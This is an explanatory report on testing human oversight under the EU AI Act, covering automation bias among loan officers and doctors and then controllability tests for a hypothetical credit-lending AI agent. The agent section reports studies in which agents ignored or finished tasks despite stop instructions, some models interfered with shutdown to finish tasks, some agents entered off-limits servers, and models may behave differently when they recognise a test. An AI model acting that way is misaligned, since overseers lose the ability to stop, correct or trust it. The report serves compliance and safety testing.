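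*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The doctors saw both aids together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The signal would also fail if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

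### Why the findings differ

Unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, who trusted AI too little, the doctors trusted it too much. In another hiring experiment, which resembles the doctors' trial, people who received advice from a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the University of Washington researchers simulated the AI and gave the qualified candidates equal credentials. That may account for much of the difference, because participants had no obvious reason to disagree with the AI.

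The choice of participants also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Results from online workers therefore probably overstate the bias among loan officers, although the trial in Pakistan shows that experts can have it too.

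The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work. This is a good reason to make reversing the loan system's refusals as easy as accepting them.

### A worked test

Planting errors gives the bank enough of them to measure how often people catch them, whereas a good system may make too few real ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which only 120 of the 5,264 predictions shown to pathologists (2.3%) were wrong.

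In this invented test, three teams of loan officers each review the same 200 past applications. The system's recommendation is correct for 180 of them, and the bank has planted a wrong recommendation in each of the other 20.

| Measure | System alone | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | None | 2 of 20 (10%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct outputs wrongly overruled | None | 2 of 180 (1.1%) | 14 of 180 (7.8%) | 4 of 180 (2.2%) |
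| Correct final decisions | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Average time per application | None | 20 seconds | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |

Teams A and B both reach 90% accuracy, the same as the system without oversight. Team A catches almost no errors, and 20 seconds per case is barely enough time to open the file. Team B reads the applications and finds most of the errors, but introduces as many new ones as it corrects. Team A may need more time per case, whereas Team B needs to learn when the system is right. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, and neither would the number of overrides, which is highest for Team B.

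The share of correct final decisions is:

share of correct outputs × (1 − rate of wrong overrulings) + share of wrong outputs × rate of errors caught

For Team C, this gives 0.90 × 0.978 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 95%. But if only 2% of the system's outputs are wrong in everyday use and Team C's rates stay the same, the result is 0.98 × 0.978 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 97.2%, which is worse than the 98% that the system achieves alone. The more accurate the system is, the fewer correct outputs an overseer can overrule without making the overall result worse.

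Team C may still be useful, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Catching a refusal based on someone else's debts may justify several unnecessary reviews of good decisions. The bank should decide before the test how much each kind of mistake matters.

It should also look at which errors its staff catch. Suppose ten of the planted errors are mistyped incomes, and ten are refusals of recent migrants because the system gave too much weight to their short credit histories. Team C might catch all ten typing errors but only four of the unfair refusals. An officer can spot a wrong income in a single file, but unfair weighting is much easier to see in figures for hundreds of applicants, which the officer may never receive.

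The choice of denominator can also make overseers look more reliable than they are. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among those where it was wrong. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. A bank that tests its officers without time pressure could miss this effect.

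Twenty planted errors are too few for a firm conclusion, just as 20 younger women were too few in the study of the tumour software. To estimate a detection rate of 70% to within ten percentage points, the bank needs about 80 planted errors. If one application in ten contains an error, officers would have to review 800 applications, which would take 80 hours at Team C's pace. Ten officers could do this in a day.

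### Experiments and checklists

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of test with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the officers have been trained on automation bias and that the system has a stop button. This takes few resources, but Team A could pass. In an experiment, officers would oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override only the outputs they should. Researchers could also compare different displays or working conditions.

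Experiments require specialists in human behaviour, and a result from one bank may not hold at another. It is also unclear when to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and running an experiment only if it gives no clear answer. That order seems risky, since Team A's paperwork could be clear and no experiment would follow. A short test with planted errors would be a better starting point for any system whose safety depends on human review.

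The guidance of two public bodies already includes tests of whether people catch a system's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, offers them a self-assessment in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 for providers and deployers. The guide predates the Omnibus.

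| Subject | Langer and colleagues | EDPS | AESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with errors | A study of overseers at work | Regular planted anomalies, if they harm nobody | A "forced error" mode for test environments |
| What to measure | Errors detected, interventions, correct overrides | Error detection, override frequency, accuracy and speed of responses | Overseers' responses to the false outputs |
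| Working conditions | Job design as something to compare | Workload limits, rotation between tasks, rest after demanding decisions | Mainly training and clear procedures |
| Pass mark | None | None | None |

The EDPS document comes closest to the worked test. The EDPS also suggests occasionally testing staff without the system, which would show the bank whether its officers can still judge an application themselves. But the EDPS says the document is not a formal compliance tool, and an institution can tick the box for having defined an error detection rate even if that rate is very low.

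AESIA's forced error mode is a good idea because the provider builds it once and every deployer can use it. The bank would run it before launch and again when it trains new staff. But the guide's list of documents includes only manuals describing the function, not the test results. An authority that followed the list would learn that the bank could test its officers, but not how many errors they caught.

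AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system. This works for loan decisions, but the power-grid software has to switch off a fallen line within seconds. Its overseers can only monitor it and step in, so a test would have to measure whether they notice a fault in time.

The Act may already require some testing of this kind. Under Article 9, a provider's tests must ensure that the system meets the requirements of the same section, which include Article 14 on human oversight. Nobody can establish whether people can effectively oversee a system without observing some people who try, so it would be unconvincing for a provider to argue that it only has to test the system and not the people who use it.

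The forthcoming standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight. If it requires only documented procedures, a provider that follows it could gain a presumption of conformity without measuring how often overseers catch the system's errors.

### An impossible demand or a demand for good design

Critics argue that Article 14's human oversight requirement wrongly assumes that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that studies have found people to be poor at this. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper argues that Article 14 anticipates automation bias but cannot prevent it.

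The 45.5% is a share of the errors, not of the diagnoses. If AI halved the number of errors and automation bias caused nearly half of the remaining errors, patients would still be much better off. But the critics are right that telling people about a bias does not eliminate it, as the trial in Pakistan suggests.

In the opposing view, oversight is a matter of design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that whether people detect errors depends on how visible the errors are, how capable the overseers are and how well the available interventions work. Providers and deployers can improve all three. This view fits the text better, since Article 14 is addressed to the people who design the system and does not require overseers to be infallible. The traffic-light trial shows that a design change can help.

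The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit that carried out the Joint Research Centre's study, considers human oversight alone insufficient to prevent discrimination. No display will let a loan officer see a pattern that exists only across thousands of applications, so the bank also has to monitor its decisions as a whole. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until its developers have fixed it.

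Article 14 is therefore a reasonable demand on designers, but a poor basis for assuming that a person will catch the system's errors. If a provider lowers the estimated risk in its technical file because an officer reviews every refusal, it should state the measured catch rate beside that estimate. With officers like those in Team A, the review would prevent only one wrongful refusal in ten.

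## An AI agent: tests of whether it can be steered and stopped

The loan officers in the last example reviewed one recommendation at a time. Suppose the bank buys an AI agent, software in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out through other programs. The agent reads a customer's loan application, asks for missing documents, orders a credit report, scores the applicant, sends an offer or a refusal, and pays out the loan. An officer must approve refusals and payouts, and can take over an application or stop the agent at any time. The software company that sells the agent is the provider, and the bank is the deployer.

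An officer who notices a mistake can prevent harm only if the agent responds to the officer's commands.

### How the Act applies to agents

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, so they are not a separate category. The credit agent is high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III because it evaluates people's creditworthiness. Ordering documents or making payments would not be high-risk on its own. But the law firm William Fry notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. The provider therefore has to test the payments as well as the scores.

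*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider should start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the credit agent, this list would include the credit agency, the e-mail server and the payment system, and would show the provider what to test. The Commission has offered little further help so far and calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", although the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

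### Controllability and the handover of control

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. The controller can be a person or another program. To be controllable, the system must be able to show the controller its state, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The specification describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

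For the credit agent, the first condition means that an officer can see which step each application has reached. A screen that shows only "processing" is not enough, because the officer cannot tell from it whether the money has left the bank.

ISO/IEC uses "control point" for any part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control, such as a pause button or a switch that blocks payments. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The transfer does not itself change what the system does. An officer who takes over a loan application needs control of the decision, the e-mails and the payment together, because an officer who controlled only the decision could refuse the loan while the agent was still sending the offer.

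A transfer also takes time and effort. The officer needs the applicant's documents and a list of the steps the agent has finished. If finding them takes 20 minutes, officers will probably hesitate to take over.

The specification defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts uncertain states as unsafe. A provider should not simply copy this definition, as the specification's own lending example shows. In that example, an AI system wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks the loan, which ISO/IEC treats as a failure that does not make the system's state unsafe. The error does the bank little harm, but it denies the applicant a loan, and the Act protects applicants' rights. The credit agent's provider could define a safe state as one in which no refusal goes out and an officer picks up each stopped application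 within one working day.

### Why a stop is harder to specify for an agent

An agent is harder to stop than a program that only scores applications. A score has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent may be halfway through a payment or may have started other programs that keep running without it. The provider therefore has to specify what must stop, how quickly, and what state each application should be in afterwards.

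| Step in progress when the stop arrives | What could go wrong | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | The application sits unnoticed | The application is in the officers' queue |
| Ordering a credit report | The agent orders a second report after a restart | The order is on record and the report goes to an officer |
| Sending an offer | The customer accepts an offer that staff know nothing about | An officer can see whether the offer went out |
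| Paying out the loan | The agent pays twice after a restart | No new payment starts until the payment system confirms what happened to the first |

Stopping the agent instantly can be worse than letting it finish a step. If it has sent a payment but not recorded it, the bank can't be sure whether the payment was made. The provider could let the agent record a payment it has already sent, but not start another. A pause needs further rules, because the credit report may be out of date by the time the agent resumes.

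The table can never be complete. ISO/IEC warns that systems built with deep learning can always have unidentified states, because their developers cannot predict every possible output.

### Stopping and pausing

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents obey an instruction to stop. Agents built on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, checked a server's disk space, memory and load. After the first or second command, they received the instruction. It appeared in a command's output in 20 trials and as a message in the conversation in another 20. No agent stopped in any of the 40 trials. None mentioned the instruction when it was in the output. All 20 that received it as a message acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. In a later test with the instruction in the output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

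Munirathinam then had the software around the model end the agent's work as soon as the halt signal appeared. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials of a simulated task, across six models. Asking the same models to stop worked in 28 of 120 trials. The models are old, so these rates are weak evidence of how an agent on sale in 2028 would behave. An enforced stop should keep its advantage with newer models, because it does not depend on how the model responds.

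Munirathinam acknowledges that the result of 120 out of 120 is less impressive than it looks, because the software could hardly do anything else once it received the signal. The software also has no effect on anything outside the loop it controls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports this kind of gap in Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop program for running agents. No new tool or request started after a stop, but a 30-second command that was already running continued to the end in all three tries, and in the credit agent such a command could be a payout.

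The provider should therefore send a stop during each step in the table, wait several minutes, and then check the payment system and the e-mail server, because the agent's own screen is not good enough evidence that it has stopped. Joshi also describes a useful test of what remains after a crash, in which the tester ends the program after the second of three results and checks that the first two are on record in the right order. Every action the agent started should appear exactly once, as finished, failed or not run.

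Joshi tested only one program, without a second assessor. However, Joshi built the program and still reported that it failed 14 of 30 checklist items, so the assessment was probably not too lenient.

### Following corrections

An officer often wants to change the agent's task without stopping it, for example because the customer now needs €15,000 instead of €20,000. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark that tests this on 165 web tasks, from online shopping to finding places on a map. Each agent starts with an incomplete or wrong request. About 60% of the way through the task, it receives a message that adds, corrects or withdraws a detail.

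When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models, completing about 55% of the tasks, while the worst model completed about 23%. Most agents that succeeded finished within about ten actions of the message, so extra time helped little.

A success rate of 55% would be useless to a bank, but the agents failed some tasks for reasons other than not following the correction. The agents in the comparison runs never received the extra message, so a failed task could mean either that the agent ignored the message or that the task was too hard. The credit agent's provider can tell these causes apart by running each test application twice, once with the right amount from the start and once with a correction halfway through. If the agent handles 95 of 100 applications properly in the first run and 80 in the second, the correction accounts for 15 of the 20 failures in the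 second run.

The provider also has to check whether the agent still uses the old amount anywhere. An agent could put €15,000 in the contract but still use €20,000 to calculate whether the customer can afford the loan. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models that do well on undisturbed tasks can do worse when they are interrupted or the task changes, so this test is still needed even if the agent handles ordinary applications well.

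### Staying within permissions

Munirathinam also tested whether agents respect a notice that a server is off-limits. The agents had valid logins and were given the harmless task of checking the free disk space. Across four models, they withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, GPT-4o did so in 15 of 20 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 11 of 20. A fifth model, Llama 3.3, rarely registered the notice.

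Notices are therefore a poor way to protect customers' accounts. Nannini and colleagues want providers to use controls outside the language model to limit an agent's access rights. In one of their examples, an e-mail agent that only needs to read messages has no right to send or delete them. The credit agent could access the applicant's credit report but not a spouse's, and the payment system could accept only the amount and account number in the approved contract.

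The provider can test these limits by setting tasks in which breaking them would be useful. In one, the spouse's credit report might settle a doubt about the household's income. The provider would record how often the agent requests the report and how often it receives it, which should be never. A sudden rise in requests after a model update would show that the agent now relies more heavily on the outer limits to stop it.

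Those limits can themselves be faulty. Crewroom passed three of the nine items on permissions in Joshi's checklist and failed four, including one that concerned hiding stored logins from the agent's tools. Joshi did not test the remaining two.

### Asking before irreversible steps

Toolkits for building agents usually include a function that pauses the agent until a person approves an action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined six widely used toolkits, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back that action, but another action in the same step went ahead.

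The credit agent might send an officer a request to approve a €20,000 payout and, in the same step, e-mail the customer that the money is on its way. By the time the officer rejects the payout, the customer has already read the e-mail and signed a contract for a car.

Khan found the fault with small test programs that used no language model, which shows that it lies in the toolkits. When live models ran the unmodified toolkits, an action went ahead when it should have been stopped in 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18%. The fault had no effect on more realistic customer-service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time. A bank should not rely on this, because the next version of the model may work differently.

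Some cancelled or timed-out actions also took effect after the toolkit had reported that they were over. Khan's remedy was a separate gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. The gate blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it only works if the agent cannot bypass it.

The credit agent's provider can easily reproduce this test. It prepares applications that lead the agent to attempt a payout and an e-mail together, leaves the approval request unanswered for an hour, then rejects it. The agent fails if it sends any e-mail or payment during that hour. The provider also has to decide which steps need approval. If the agent asks for approval every time it opens a document, officers may start approving requests as carelessly as Team A reviewed loan applications.

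### Undoing what the agent has done

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees, because an officer can approve a payment that nobody can reverse. A provider has to test each guarantee.

*Cordon* (2026) proposes software that can roll back changes to local data, such as the bank's own draft records, and holds back outside actions, such as e-mails, until they have passed validation. Once an e-mail has gone out, the bank can only compensate for it, for example with an apology and a corrected offer.

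Deleting a step from the agent's conversation does not undo its effects. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a changed file stays changed and a request stays sent. It also cites an audit in which traces of an abandoned attempt, left on the server that ran the model, changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Similarly, if a customer uploads someone else's payslip by mistake and an officer removes it, the payslip could still affect the customer's score. The provider can test for this by comparing the new score with the score of an identical application that never contained the payslip.

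Restoring an earlier saved state can also repeat actions. In both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested, an action from before a pause ran again when the agent resumed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* considers a retry safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not happen, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the system filters out duplicates. The credit agent's provider could interrupt 100 payouts, restore the saved state each time, and check that the bank's records show exactly 100 payments.

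### What 300 successful stops prove

Suppose the provider tries to stop the agent 300 times and succeeds every time. By the same rule as in the face-recognition tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 independent successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. At that rate, if the bank discovers a fault and stops the agent while it is handling 2,000 applications, about 20 could still go ahead.

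The provider also has to divide its trials sensibly among the steps. If it splits 300 trials equally among the four steps in the earlier table, only 75 test a stop during a payout, and the failure rate for those stops could be as high as 3.9%.

The calculation changes if the trials are not independent. Suppose the provider used only 30 different applications and stopped the agent ten times on each. An agent that stops properly once on an application will probably do so again on the same one, so the repeats add less information than new applications would. A common approximation is:

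effective number of trials = 300 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between trials on the same application. It is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if they always give the same result.

| Correlation *r* | Effective number of trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The provider cannot estimate *r* from these trials, because all 300 had the same result. It could estimate *r* from an earlier version of the agent that sometimes failed, or assume the worst value of *r* and claim only 9.5%. Using 300 different applications would be better, and the provider has little excuse not to, since software can run such trials overnight.

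Even with 300 different applications, trials run only on a working network do not test what happens when a stop command never arrives. ISO/IEC lists a communication interruption among the causes of an "out of control state", in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions. In that case, all 2,000 applications could go ahead. The provider needs a separate test in which it cuts the connection and checks that the agent halts by itself.

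### Where the results belong in the compliance documents

For stops during payouts, the provider might apply a 1% Article 9 threshold to the upper end of the confidence interval, not just to the observed rate. The results go into several documents. In the technical file, point 2(e) of Annex IV covers the provider's assessment of the oversight measures needed, point 2(g) covers test procedures, metrics and signed reports, and point 3 covers the system's limitations and how people monitor and control it.

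| Test | Technical file | Instructions for use | Monitoring plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause | 2(g): trials and failures for each step; 3: the safe state for each step | How to stop one application or all of them, and what staff must then finish | Any action logged after a stop |
| Correction | 2(g): results with and without a correction; 3: changes that often go wrong | When to restart an application instead of correcting it | Corrections that staff have to repeat |
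| Permissions | 2(g): forbidden requests, and how many got through | The access rights that the bank should grant | Blocked requests per month |
| Approval | 2(e): why these steps need a person; 2(g): actions during a pause | Which steps wait for approval, and what a rejection prevents | Payments or e-mails logged before approval |
| Reversal | 2(g): duplicate payments after a restart; 3: effects that nobody can undo | How to reverse each step or compensate for it | Duplicate payments and withdrawn offers |

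A poor result can also change the assessment under point 2(e). If the affordability calculation often still uses the old amount after a correction, the provider might require an officer to check it every time.

An assessor could ask for much less. Buscemi and colleagues list manual override and a fallback to human control among their checks for high-risk systems, but classify both as controls rather than tests, so an assessor would only confirm that these functions exist. All five toolkits that failed Khan's approval test had an approval function, so confirming that it existed would not have revealed the fault.

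The results are less useful to the underlying model's developer when it examines loss of control under the Code of Practice. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. An enforced stop mostly tests the software around the model, so the developer would learn little about this risk from 300 successful stops. Trials that rely on the model to obey a request are more relevant. Munirathinam cites research in which some models interfered with a shutdown to finish their task. The credit agent's provider should report similar behaviour to the developer, and their agreement under Article 25(4) could specify how.

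### What the tests cannot establish

None of these tests creates a presumption of conformity, and Nannini and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC documents do not create one on their own either. A provider that follows TS 8200 closely still has to explain why its agent meets Articles 9, 14 and 15. According to the same paper, The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, expects that the planned European standards will not adequately address the risks from agents.

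The results also apply only to the version the provider tested. A new language model could change how the agent handles corrections, and a new payment program could keep running after a stop. An agent that remembers earlier applications may change without any update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This seems right, because a provider can't show that an agent still complies without knowing what has changed. The credit agent's provider can avoid much of the problem by fixing the model version, clearing the agent's memory after each application, and repeating the tests after every update.

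In these trials a program sends the stop command at the right moment, so they don't test whether a person would send it. In the bank, an officer first has to notice that something is wrong. If officers notice 70% of serious errors in time and the stop works 99% of the time, they prevent about 69% of those errors. Improving the stop to 99.9% would raise that figure by less than one percentage point. An authority should ask for tests of both the agent and the people overseeing it, because testing the agent is much cheaper and a provider may be tempted to present those tests alone as evidence of effective oversight.

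A model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in everyday work. It could recognise one from invented names or from a stop that always comes at the same step. Repeating the same kind of trial would not help, because every trial would have the same flaw. An enforced stop is less vulnerable because it does not depend on the model's cooperation. To test corrections and requests to stop, the provider can use realistic applications and vary the timing, and the bank can hold unannounced drills on live applications. A drill before the payout step causes the bank little disruption, since an officer can finish the application by hand.
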